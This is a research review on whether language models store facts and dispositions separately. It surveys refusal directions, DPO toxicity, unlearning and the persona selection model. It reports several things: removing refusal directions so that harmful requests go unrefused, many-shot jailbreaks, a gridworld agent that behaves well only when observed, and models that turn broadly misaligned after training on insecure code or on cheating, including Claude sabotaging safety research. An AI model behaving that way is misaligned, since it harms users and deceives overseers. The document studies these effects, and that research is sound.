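Several groups of researchers have compared facts with dispositions directly, without using skills as a stand-in. They looked at what post-training changes, which unlearning methods work on which target, and whether a tendency survives when a model loses access to facts. They usually found that facts and dispositions differed, but in most cases they had also treated the two differently, which could explain the result.

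### What post-training changes

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares pretrained "base" models with post-trained models made from them. The Llama-3.1-8B models were the base model, a version fine-tuned only on example conversations (SFT), and the finished assistant (Instruct).

To locate facts, they used a variant of Meng and colleagues' causal tracing. They prompted the model to label statements true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The researchers ran the model on the false statement, replaced one internal vector with the corresponding vector from the true statement, and measured how far the answer moved toward "TRUE". They repeated this for every layer and token position to map where the information mattered.

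The maps of the base and post-trained Llama models correlated at about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. This probably overstates the agreement somewhat, because the researchers set the lower half of each map's range to zero, so the maps automatically agree wherever both values are low. At single positions they still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The contents were less stable than the locations. Vectors from a base model nearly always worked in its post-trained version, but the reverse often failed. Post-training had apparently added new ways of representing facts while leaving the old ones usable.

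Du and colleagues also computed a "truthfulness direction" from each model's activations for true and false statements. In the post-trained models, a classifier using the base model's direction separated true from false statements about as well as one using the post-trained model's own direction, with differences of less than 4 percentage points. Adding the base model's direction to a post-trained model's activations flipped its answers about as effectively as adding its own.

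The results for refusal were different. The researchers computed a refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They removed it while the model read harmful requests, which should stop refusals, and added it while the model read harmless requests, which should cause them. They counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I can't".

| Llama-3.1-8B version | Direction used | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
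|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 21% | 1% |
| Base | Its own | 17% | 59% |
| SFT | None | 99% | 1% |
| SFT | Its own | 79% | 100% |
| SFT | Base model's | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | None | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Its own | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | SFT model's | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | Base model's | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on Instruct, whose own direction controlled refusal nearly completely. The SFT model was the one partial exception. It refused 85% of harmless requests when the researchers added the base model's direction.

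This apparent contrast between stable facts and a changeable disposition is also a contrast between what the base model already had and what post-training added. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, and removing its own refusal direction lowered that only to 17%, so its direction may mark harmful topics more than any tendency to refuse them. But the base model could already judge whether Paris is in France, and there was little reason for post-training to change that ability. The researchers repeated the fact test with statements from the SFT training data, and the maps again matched almost perfectly, but the base model could presumably judge those statements already, too. A fairer test would teach new facts during post-training and track a tendency that the base model already had.

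Transfer in the other direction also weakens the case for a difference in kind. Du and colleagues found that a refusal direction from a post-trained model works in the base model, so the base model must already have had some way of turning that direction into a refusal. Post-training may mainly have linked harmful requests to that direction, which in key-value terms would be a new key for an existing value. A model that learns a new fact about a familiar city might change in much the same way.

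### Toxic neurons that training leaves in place

If post-training mostly changes links, the mechanism behind an unwanted tendency could remain after training against it. Lee, Bai and colleagues found this for toxicity, the tendency to write abusive text, in the 24-layer model GPT2-medium (*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, 2024).

Researchers first trained a linear probe to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. They then searched the model's MLPs for the value vectors most similar to the probe's direction. Many of these vectors promoted swear words or insults. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's activations lowered the average toxicity of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.305, on a scale from 0 to 1.

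Next they trained the model against toxicity with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of continuations, one preferred and one not. Its loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_+ - r_-)\big), \qquad r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ compares the probability the trained model assigns to a continuation $y$ of the prompt $x$ with the probability the original model assigned to it. The loss falls as $r$ rises for the preferred continuation relative to the other, and $\beta$ scales the gap. Toxicity fell to 0.208 after training. Yet every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original values (1 means the same direction), and the toxic value vectors barely changed.

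DPO had changed how strongly the model activated the toxic vectors. Suppose the residual stream matches a toxic neuron's key with a strength of 1, and each of 20 earlier layers shifts the stream by 0.05 away from the key. The match falls to 0 and the neuron stops writing to the stream, though no layer has changed much. Lee and colleagues describe the result of DPO as an offset, spread over the layers, that bypasses the regions where toxic neurons respond. They also showed that they could make the model toxic again just by reactivating the toxic vectors.

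*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-wrote, later confirmed part of this account. The researchers repeated the training on GPT2-medium and three larger models, and the value vectors again barely moved. To test how much the toxic neurons mattered, they took each model before DPO and set only those neurons to their average activations after DPO. If DPO worked by lowering these neurons' activations, this should have reproduced most of its effect.

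| Model | Share of DPO's effect from the 256 most toxic neurons | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | With four groups of neurons reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 23.9% | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.1% | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.5% | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.138 |

Most of the effect came from slight changes in the activity of neurons throughout the MLPs. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of these neurons contributed less to the toxic direction, and the rest contributed more. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, according to whether their value vectors pointed toward or away from toxicity and whether their activations had been positive or negative. Setting all four groups to their activations after DPO reproduced most of DPO's effect in two models and exceeded it in the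 other two. It could exceed DPO's effect because the four groups leave out every neuron that contributed more to the toxic direction.

DPO leaves the toxic value vectors in place, but reducing their activation explains only a small part of its success. Rank-one editing, by contrast, can change a fact through one matrix in one layer, though the two cases differ in method as well as target. Yang and colleagues attribute the small weight changes to the way DPO keeps the trained model close to the original, and such a method might make small changes throughout the network whatever it was teaching. Neither group trained a model to prefer one factual answer over another, which would have shown whether the changes are just as spread out for facts.

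Training can bypass facts as well as dispositions. Yoon and colleagues noted that supposedly forgotten facts often come back. In both cases, training can stop the model from producing something without removing what produced it.

### Unlearning knowledge and unlearning toxicity

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, argue that the two targets need different unlearning methods. They based their work on representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a common method for removing hazardous knowledge. RMU fine-tunes a model to reduce

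$$\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{forget}} \lVert h'_t - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{retain}} \lVert h'_t - h_t \rVert^2$$

Here $h_t$ is the original model's activation at token $t$, and $h'_t$ is the changed model's. The first term pushes activations on hazardous text toward a random direction $u$ with length $c$, so later layers receive something close to noise. The second term keeps activations on ordinary text as they were, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Atil and colleagues changed this objective to compare only the directions of the vectors and let the training procedure adjust $\alpha$.

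Reusing the knowledge objective on toxic text reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3%. The researchers then trained a separate toxicity probe at each of several layers and found that the directions often differed a good deal from layer to layer. Their second objective therefore uses a different direction $w_i$ for each layer $i$:

$$\sum_i \big(h'^{(i)} \cdot w_i\big)^2$$

This sum is zero when the activations on toxic text have no component along any of the toxicity directions. Applying the objective to nine layers reduced toxicity by 6 to 24%, depending on the model.

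Taken alone, these percentages suggest that toxicity is stored differently from knowledge, but the combined scores are less clear. Each score multiplies how well the model has forgotten its target by how well it still performs on a general exam, with corrections for guessing, so higher is better. The knowledge to be forgotten was about biological and cyber weapons.

| Model | Knowledge: original | Knowledge: RMU | Knowledge: new objective | Toxicity: original | Toxicity: RMU | Toxicity: new objective |
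|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

RMU, a method designed to remove knowledge, barely improved the knowledge score on three of the four models. If it doesn't reliably remove knowledge, its failure on toxicity is weak evidence about how toxicity is stored. The new knowledge objective did better on three models but scored 0.00 on Llama. Given the formula, Llama's performance on the general exam had almost certainly fallen to the level of guessing. A variant of RMU that adjusts $c$ also scored 0.00 on Mistral.

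Atil and colleagues also don't report how the toxicity objective performs on hazardous knowledge. If it removed that knowledge too, the natural conclusion would be that it is simply a better objective. The two objectives differ in several ways, including the number of layers and whether the target direction is learned or random. The number of layers seems to matter a good deal. When the researchers applied the toxicity objective to only one or two layers of Llama, toxicity stayed near its original level, while groups of three or more layers reduced it more on average. An objective that covered nine layers might also work better on knowledge.

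The four models have 7 to 8 billion parameters each, and the researchers acknowledge that a limited budget kept them to small models. They cite the work on refusal and on toxic neurons as their reason for expecting different mechanisms. Their experiment tests that expectation, but without the reverse comparison it shows only that one method didn't carry over from knowledge to toxicity.

### Taking away the facts and keeping the manner

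The reverse test of separability is to disrupt facts and check whether a tendency remains. *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty* (Gerard, Chang and Volkova, 2025) applies this test to how online communities react to contested news, using Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers on Telegram and conservative and liberal Americans on Twitter. After the killing of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, for instance, Russian bloggers tended to call the reports staged or cite official denials, while Ukrainian bloggers often listed the physical evidence.

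The researchers made language models respond like members of a community, either with an instruction ("You are a Russian war blogger") or by fine-tuning on posts from before a particular event. They then suppressed the models' knowledge of that event. To do this, they computed a direction for the event by contrasting 100 texts about it with texts about related events. They presumed that attention heads whose output resembled this direction carried information about the event, and scaled those heads down to almost zero.

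The suppression cut accuracy on direct fill-in-the-blank questions about Bucha from 92.3% to 1.3%, while accuracy on unrelated facts was 98.0%. Accuracy on indirect questions, such as asking for a Ukrainian town that starts with B and had civilian casualties, fell from 91.8% to 4.8%. One model described a castle in Austria when asked what had happened in Bucha.

Gerard and colleagues then gave the models news snippets with the names removed and had a classifier label the manner of each response. They compared the mix of labels with the community's own, using a measure that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Models that imitated the right community stayed close to it even without knowledge of the event. Models that imitated the opposing community, or none, scored between 0.300 and 0.435. The imitations were also steady. Over five responses to the same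 prompt, the entropy of the labels was below 0.7 bits, against more than 1.2 for the controls. (Four identical labels and one different one would give 0.72 bits.)

But suppressing facts doesn't necessarily delete them. The method changes no weights and leaves the MLPs alone, so the facts may still be there but unreadable, like the memorized sequences in Peng and colleagues' small transformer. Gerard and colleagues concede that they can't guarantee complete removal.

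This hardly matters for their main conclusion. If the model can't retrieve what happened in Bucha, its response is unlikely to depend on retrieving it, even if the fact is still stored. The bigger difficulty is that they targeted knowledge about one event but not knowledge about the community. A model that still has the information that Russian war bloggers dismiss Western reports as provocations can apply it to any new report. The surviving "manner" could therefore itself be factual knowledge that the model uses, at least in the versions that depended on an instruction.

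The result is also a single dissociation, because the researchers didn't try to remove a community's manner while preserving knowledge of the event. Unrelated facts survived the suppression as well as the manner did, so the experiment doesn't show that dispositions are easier to separate from facts than facts are from one another.

### A failed attempt to install dispositions

Trying to add a disposition without damaging a model's knowledge raises the same question of whether the two are separable. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (Sadasivan, 2026) reports a series of failed attempts to make five small models (0.6 to 2.3 billion parameters) check their work, admit uncertainty and use feedback. One hypothesis behind the work was that dispositions are in attention and content is in MLPs.

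The project began by fine-tuning small models on answers from larger ones that showed the desired habits. Measurement errors produced the apparent initial gains of 15.3 points on a programming test and 33.9 on a measure of appropriate uncertainty. The programming test had cut off answers at 512 tokens, which hurt the original model more than the trained one. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the original solved 36.0% of the problems and the trained model 28.0%. The uncertainty gain disappeared when the judge, another language model, scored both models under the same instructions.

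Training did change the models' style, and they began to write phrases such as "let me reconsider", but they fixed their answers after a correction only 7.5% of the time, down from 10.5% before training. In an experiment on French cooking, Sadasivan trained only the attention weights of Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google. The share of required facts in its answers fell from 45.2% to 37.9%, although the training answers contained the right facts. The drop fits the evidence that changes to attention can block access to facts in the MLPs, but it doesn't establish that this happened here.

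Two other approaches did not change the weights. The first scaled down the attention heads that seemed most related to a disposition. It produced no reliable improvement in five attempts, and in one of them the disposition didn't change while factual accuracy fell by 7 points. The second used a probe on the activations at the end of an answer, which was meant to detect wrong answers so that the system could add a hedge. The probe seemed to work on the original prompts, scoring 0.683 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but it scored 0.516 on new prompts. Probes for four dispositions did no better.

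This is some evidence against the idea that small models keep dispositions in a separate, adjustable place. How strong it is depends on whether the targets were really dispositions. Admitting uncertainty at the right moments requires an ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and Gemma showed little sign of it, answering confidently 91.4% of the time when it was right and 90.5% when it was wrong. If Gemma lacks that ability, no change in tendency can produce the behavior. The training did install a tendency to write self-correcting phrases, so it may have failed mostly at teaching a skill.

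The work is also a preprint by one person on very small models, and two of the three approaches were tested only on cooking questions. Sadasivan leaves open whether the methods would work on larger models, and whether rewarding successful outcomes, such as code that runs, would work better than imitating a teacher's answers.

### Boundaries that training creates

All these researchers looked for a boundary in models that others had already pretrained. It is also possible to create one. Ordinary training lets every example change every weight, but Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, developed a method that lets developers choose which examples change which parts of a network. In its simplest form, the update to a weight $\theta_j$ after an example $x$ is

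$$\Delta\theta_j = -\eta\, m_j(x)\, \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

The derivative describes how the error $L$ changes with the weight, and $\eta$ is a small step size. The mask $m_j(x)$ is the addition. It is 1 if the example may change this weight and 0 if it may not. (Cloud's team placed its masks on activations, which also blocks the updates to the weights that feed into them.)

Cloud's team used the method to isolate knowledge of virology in a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. They confined what the model learned from 20 words, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers, and deleted those neurons after training. Deleting them damaged the model generally, so the team repaired it with a little ordinary training, then retrained it on two texts about hazardous biology to see whether the knowledge would come back. The model's error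 on such texts remained 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 on general text. Leaving the 20 words out of the calculation barely changed the result, so the deleted neurons had held more than those words.

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the chosen neurons have learned something useful from the selected words, they also help with related text, so the rest of the network is less likely to learn the same thing. In another model, Cloud and colleagues confined the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. The entry also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, though the researchers had selected none of those words.

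They used the same idea on two goal-seeking behaviors in a much simpler setting. An agent moved around a 25-square grid containing a diamond and a ghost, and an episode ended when it reached either one. The researchers wanted it to seek diamonds, but in most episodes the training procedure had no information about which one it had reached. The agent could detect whether a square was under observation. Trained with ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid ghosts when under observation and to go to nearby ghosts otherwise.

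To apply gradient routing, the researchers gave the agent two small expert networks and a third network that set how much weight each expert got. When the agent reached an observed diamond, only the diamond expert learned from the episode, and when it reached an observed ghost, only the ghost expert did. All three networks learned from unobserved episodes. After training, the researchers switched off the ghost expert, and the agent went for diamonds even where nobody was observing. With 5% of squares under observation, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much observation.

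So the same technique can isolate both knowledge and a behavior, but the two demonstrations are hard to compare. The language model had to separate virology from everything else it was learning about biology, while the agent had only two goals and began with a separate expert for each. Switching off the ghost expert may have removed the ability to find ghosts as well as the tendency to seek them, so the experiment doesn't separate the disposition from the skill. Cloud and colleagues describe the setting as simplistic and narrow.

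Even a perfect separation in both cases wouldn't show that knowledge and goals are naturally separate. In their first experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress and redraw handwritten digits, and used gradient routing to put the digits 0 to 4 in one half of its internal code and 5 to 9 in the other. The separation was nearly complete, but it was there because the researchers had chosen that boundary. The digits 4 and 5 don't differ in kind, and a network trained only on one group learns a code that also works well for redrawing the other.

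Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, made such a boundary adjustable. They used selective gradient masking, a refinement of gradient routing from 2025, to train six models on the same Wikipedia articles. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. While masking was on, biology articles could change only the reserved weights. They also trained the model on some of the other articles with the reserved part switched off, so that it would learn to work without that part. The six models differed only in how much of their training used masking, from none to all.

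The more masking a model received, the further its activations for biology were from its activations for other subjects. This also made biology easier to remove. The researchers applied three ordinary unlearning methods to all six models, without deleting the reserved part. With two of the methods, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the unmasked model for the same amount of biology forgotten. With the third, the benefit was small and uncertain.

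All of this was factual text, and the models had the same architecture and saw the same articles, but how cleanly biology could be removed varied with the training procedure. The way a model is trained can therefore make some knowledge easier to remove cleanly than other knowledge. If refusal turns out to be easier to remove than geography, one possible reason is that developers taught refusal late and with a narrow set of examples, while the model learned geography from many kinds of text.

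Gradient routing could still help answer the question if researchers used it to compare facts with tendencies. They could try to confine a set of facts to one part of a language model and a tendency, such as answering in French, to another part of the same size, using equal amounts of training text. They could then delete each part and measure how much of what it was meant to hold remained. If tendencies consistently remained after deletion and facts did not, that would be better evidence of a difference in kind than successfully isolating either one.

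## Dispositions as knowledge of how a persona acts

Language models learn a great deal about how people behave, so they can predict what Napoleon, an angry customer or a patient teacher would write next. A chat model's dispositions could be more knowledge of this sort, about the Assistant, the character whose replies it writes. To be polite, the model would only have to learn that the Assistant is polite. If so, dispositions are a kind of factual knowledge, whereas most of the experiments so far treated them as separate from it. This view explains some strange experimental results well, but it is less able to explain why a model acts as one character when it can predict so many.

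### Authors and characters

The view starts from what a model has to learn to predict text by many different people. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its writers believe a set of statements A, some believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten statements by a single writer and doesn't identify the writer's type. Andreas generated 10,000 of these articles and trained a small network to predict them.

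Of the articles the network wrote, 31% fit an A author, 33% fit a B author, and 36% fit only an author who believes everything. A linear probe on the activations at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy, which may be close to the best possible score. If each token is one statement, and A and B are equally large and don't overlap, an author who believes everything will open with five statements from the same set 1 time in 16, so even a perfect classifier would score about 98%. Setting the network's initial activations to their average for A authors made it write A statements 89% of the time.

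This network contradicts itself from one article to the next, so it has no consistent beliefs of its own. But it estimates who is writing, and that estimate controls what it writes. Andreas finds the same double role in a model that Alec Radford and others trained in 2017 on 82 million Amazon reviews. The activity of one neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a reviewer had given a good or bad rating, although the model never saw the ratings. Fixing the neuron at its highest or lowest value made the model write favorable or unfavorable reviews. The neuron's activity is therefore information about the reviewer when the model reads and a tendency to praise or complain when it writes.

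*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applied the idea to chatbots. A developer can turn a text predictor into a chatbot by putting a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue before the user's first message. The model then continues the text as someone who fits the description would. Shanahan and colleagues, crediting the pseudonymous writer janus, describe a distribution of characters that narrows as the conversation goes on, rather than one character chosen in advance. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot agrees to think of an object but only keeps each answer consistent with its earlier ones, without picking an object. If the user gives up and regenerates the final answer several times, the chatbot will sometimes name different objects.

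On this account, a model states facts as part of playing a role. When asked for the capital of France, it answers "Paris" because a knowledgeable assistant would, but it might answer "Lyon" if it were playing a dishonest character. The results of a factual knowledge test therefore also depend on which character the model is playing.

Shanahan and colleagues wrote about models that had not been trained with reinforcement learning, and they took no position on whether the characters exist as representations inside the network. Anyone who explains a finished assistant's dispositions this way has to argue that the account still holds after reinforcement learning and that the network represents the characters.

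### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make that case in *The Persona Selection Model*. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and don't claim that the basic idea is original. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then gives the model evidence about which of these personas the Assistant resembles, and fills in the details of the Assistant's character.

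Applied to facts and dispositions, the argument goes like this:

- To predict human text well, a model has to represent the characters who write it or appear in it.
- The Assistant is one of these characters, and post-training refines it without turning it into something of another kind.
- What a chat model does in a conversation follows from its picture of the Assistant.
- So the model's dispositions are things it has learned about the Assistant.

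The third step goes beyond what Marks and colleagues claim, and it needs the most scrutiny. They hold that the Assistant's traits are a key influence on behavior, but they leave open what else influences it.

In symbols, the probability of a reply $y$ to a text $x$ is a mixture of what different characters $c$ would write:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c)$$

The selection term, $p(c \mid x)$, is the probability that the Assistant is character $c$, given the text so far, $x$. The behavior term, $p(y \mid x, c)$, is the probability that this character would give reply $y$.

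Suppose someone asks a model in English about the Eiffel Tower, and the model could answer as one of two characters. It assigns a probability of 0.9 to an American teacher, who answers in French 1% of the time, and 0.1 to a Parisian guide, who does so 90% of the time. The model then answers in French about 10% of the time ($0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.9$). Training could raise that figure by making the guide more probable, or by teaching the model that American teachers like to show off their French.

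Post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants, so the prompt can still shift which one the model plays. Marks and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaks this way. The user fills the prompt with examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests, which are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with everything. They also accept that post-training can teach new skills. For example, no character in the pretraining text knows the format Claude uses to call other software, so the model has to learn it during post-training, as something the Assistant knows how to do.

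### What insecure code implies about its author

The theory is strongest when explaining why narrow training can change a model broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and others fine-tuned models to write code with security holes that nobody had asked for. The models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Each training example paired a request to complete a program with a reply that introduced a security hole. In one, a medical app loads patients' insurance details with a Python function whose manual warns against using it on untrusted data. About a sixth of the replies added a command that gives every user of a computer full access to a file.

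A calculation with invented numbers shows how such examples might change the Assistant. Suppose the model starts out almost certain that the Assistant is ethical, and then trains on one reply containing insecure code that the user didn't ask for.

| Persona | Probability before | Chance of writing such code | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.00097 | 0.12 |
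| Careless | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.25 |
| Malicious | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.63 |

The last column is each product divided by their total, 0.00797. The probability that the Assistant is malicious rises from 1% to 63%, and a malicious character does many harmful things unrelated to code.

Now suppose the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on computer security, and all three characters would comply with a probability of 0.9. The products are 0.873, 0.018 and 0.009, and dividing them by their total of 0.9 gives back the original probabilities, so the example no longer carries any information about the Assistant's character. Marks and colleagues report that the model doesn't become broadly misaligned if the training prompts explicitly request the insecure code, a technique called inoculation prompting.

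Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the theory, describes a similar pair of results. Training Claude to cheat on programming tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When the training prompts asked for the cheating, Claude did not express that desire. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

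Inoculation is better evidence for the theory than emergent misalignment alone, because the model trains on the same harmful replies with or without it. If training on harmful replies just made a model more harmful, changing the request shouldn't matter so much. But a model could also learn, without any representation of characters, to write insecure code whenever someone asks for it, and this narrow association would not affect other prompts. Adding a distinctive but irrelevant phrase to the training prompts would help separate the two explanations. The phrase would give the model something narrow to associate with the code but wouldn't excuse writing it, so under the theory it should protect the model less than a request does.

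The calculation also depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Ordinary programmers often leave security holes, and if the careless character were as likely as the malicious one to write this code, the result would be 6% ethical, 63% careless and 31% malicious. Malice would still be 31 times as probable as before, and a defender of the theory can fairly say that this rise is what matters. But the same figures could have been used to explain the result if the models had only become sloppy. The explanation came after the experiment, and it would be more convincing if it had been a prediction.

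Taken literally, the calculation also predicts too much malice. A second example would raise the probability of malice to 93%, and a few hundred would make it almost certain. Models trained on insecure code do behave maliciously more often than before, but only in a minority of their replies. Evidently, each example in fine-tuning doesn't act as new evidence about a single fixed character. The model may mostly be learning what kind of programmer the Assistant is, or a thousand similar examples may have little more effect than one.

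A later result from Betley's team is harder to explain as a general shift toward bad behavior. They trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by saying that there are 38 US states. The model probably still had the information that there are 50. The training changed which character was answering, and the factual answers changed with it. This makes it hard to tell from a model's answers whether its knowledge or its disposition has changed.

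In the other experiment, the team trained a model to respond like the good Terminator of the second film. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, in which the first film takes place, the model behaved like the evil Terminator of that film. To do so, it had to draw on what it had learned about the films. Here an ordinary piece of knowledge about a character, together with a date, was enough to produce a behavioral tendency. (Training on statements about how an AI assistant behaves can have a similar effect.)

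### Sports teams and politics

A theory of this sort should be able to predict how a model will generalize. Terry (2026) tested such a prediction in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, though not explicitly as a test of the persona selection model. The study trained two copies of the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to answer a single question about their favorite sports team. The training data for one copy contained 99 answers naming teams from the American South, and the data for the other contained 98 naming teams from coastal states. Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal, in line with the regions' political reputations.

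To check, Terry asked each copy nine preregistered questions, such as how much it supported gay marriage or the immigration agency ICE on a scale from 0 to 9. Both copies had moved away from the original model in much the same way, with no consistent political direction. They supported both gun rights and abortion more than the original did. The original rated its support for ICE at 5, while both copies often gave it 0. When the copies had to explain their more extreme ratings, they sometimes wrote nonsense ("Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection") or contradicted the ratings.

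Terry suggests that the copies may have resembled each other because they learned to express opinions, which the original usually denied having, or because training made them less coherent. The result counts against the simple prediction, but it's weak evidence against the theory. Nobody has 99 favorite teams, so the training data didn't describe a believable fan from either region, and the most natural inference might be that the Assistant names teams at random. This defense is reasonable, but it is another explanation after the fact, and it shows how hard it is to predict what a set of examples will imply about the character behind them.

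### Traits inside the network

If the Assistant is one character among many, a network should represent its traits much as it represents other characters' traits. Marks and colleagues collect evidence for this, much of it from sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment.

The most direct evidence concerns emergent misalignment. Wang and others (2025; a different Wang) looked for features that became more active in OpenAI's GPT-4o after training that made it broadly misaligned. The feature that most strongly controlled the misbehavior was one they called "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. It is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. The misalignment therefore seems to have come at least partly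 from a feature the model already used to represent other people.

Chen and others (2025) found directions in a model's activations for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Adding one of these "persona vectors" to the activations produces the matching behavior. Prompt instructions and training data both shift a model along these vectors, as one would expect if both act on the selection term. The evil vector breaks down into finer features, including ones for insults and psychological manipulation, that are active on ordinary pretraining text.

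Lu and others measured an "Assistant Axis", a direction in the activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. The Assistant is at one extreme, close to helpful human professionals. Pushing a model's activations toward the other extreme seems to make it identify less consistently as an AI assistant, and some conversations, such as emotional ones, shift them the same way. The same axis exists in the corresponding base models, where it appears to represent helpful human characters, so post-training didn't create it.

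The direction that represents sarcasm in a character also produces sarcasm in the Assistant, so at least some of what drives a disposition has the same form as knowledge about other people. But this direction is more like a concept than a fact, since sarcasm by itself is neither true nor false. The link between the trait and the Assistant is more like a fact, and can have the usual form of subject, relation and attribute, as in (the Assistant, manner, polite). In key-value terms, the key would be whatever marks the text as the Assistant's turn to speak. The evidence above identifies traits but doesn't show how the network stores this link.

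The research on toxicity fits this division between trait and link. Lee and colleagues found that training against toxicity left the toxic value vectors almost unchanged but altered how strongly the model activated them. Refusal fits less well. Some features appear only after post-training (under 1% in one study), and according to Marks and colleagues, these often concern behavior specific to assistants, such as refusing requests or answering questions about the model's emotions. Similarly, Du and colleagues found that a refusal direction from the base model had almost no effect on the finished assistant. Post-training may therefore have partly built refusal, the disposition researchers have studied most closely, rather than only selecting it.

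Marks and colleagues also warn that their evidence may suffer from a streetlight effect. Features from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that a network develops from scratch in post-training. If so, researchers would mostly find features reused from pretraining, and the theory would look better supported than it is.

### Knowing how a villain acts

A model that can write Iago's lines knows in detail how a schemer manipulates people, but it doesn't necessarily manipulate its users. Two models could have the same knowledge of how every character acts and still behave very differently, because they differ in how likely they are to play each one. Suppose a villain gives harmful advice 90% of the time and an honest assistant does so 0.1% of the time. If a model plays the villain with probability 0.001 and the assistant otherwise, about 0.2% of its replies will contain harmful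 advice. If it plays the villain with probability 0.5, about 45% will.

Knowledge of how a persona acts is therefore not yet a disposition to act that way. It's closer to the honest witness's knowledge of how to lie well, which the witness doesn't use. This is the main objection to the argument that dispositions are facts. Adding more knowledge about characters doesn't answer it, because something still has to select one of those characters.

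A defender can reply that the selection is also knowledge, since $p(c \mid x)$ is an estimate of who the Assistant is. Andreas's network learned to infer who was writing an article in much the same way as it learned everything else. A text predictor needs no further motive to act on the estimate, because the sampling program turns its predictions into text. On this view, a model that represents the Assistant as honest has a belief about the Assistant, just as a model that represents Napoleon as timid has a false belief about Napoleon. The belief about the Assistant also happens to produce honest behavior.

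The trouble with this reply is that a belief about the Assistant has no facts to match in the way that a belief about Napoleon does. The two differ in direction of fit, much as a belief differs from a desire or an intention. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists say "butter" but the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake in shopping, while the detective has made a mistake in his record and should correct it.

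When a model predicts a speech by Barack Obama, its picture of him works like the detective's record, because his real speeches exist apart from the model and can show that the picture is wrong. Its picture of the Assistant works like the shopping list, because the model itself writes the Assistant's replies. If the model gives a high probability to a refusal and the Assistant then refuses, the refusal doesn't confirm the estimate, since the estimate produced it.

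Training complicates the comparison because it gives the model's picture of the Assistant example replies to match, and the error falls as the picture gets closer to them. After training, the replies follow from the picture, and nothing corrects it. The same weights thus work like a detective's record during training and like a shopping list afterwards. Human intentions may sometimes be similar, since a man who has come to believe that he always keeps his promises may keep the next one partly because of that belief.

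Andreas suggests a more measurable way to tell beliefs from desires. A belief is a part of an agent's state that carries a lot of information about what the agent has observed. A desire is independent of those observations but carries a lot of information about what the agent does. By this standard, the Assistant's character is partly a belief, since many-shot jailbreaks and emotional conversations can change it. A tendency to refuse that stayed the same whatever the prompt contained would count as a desire. But the test depends on what counts as an observation. If training examples count, a trained network can hardly have any desires, because everything it learns carries information about its training data.

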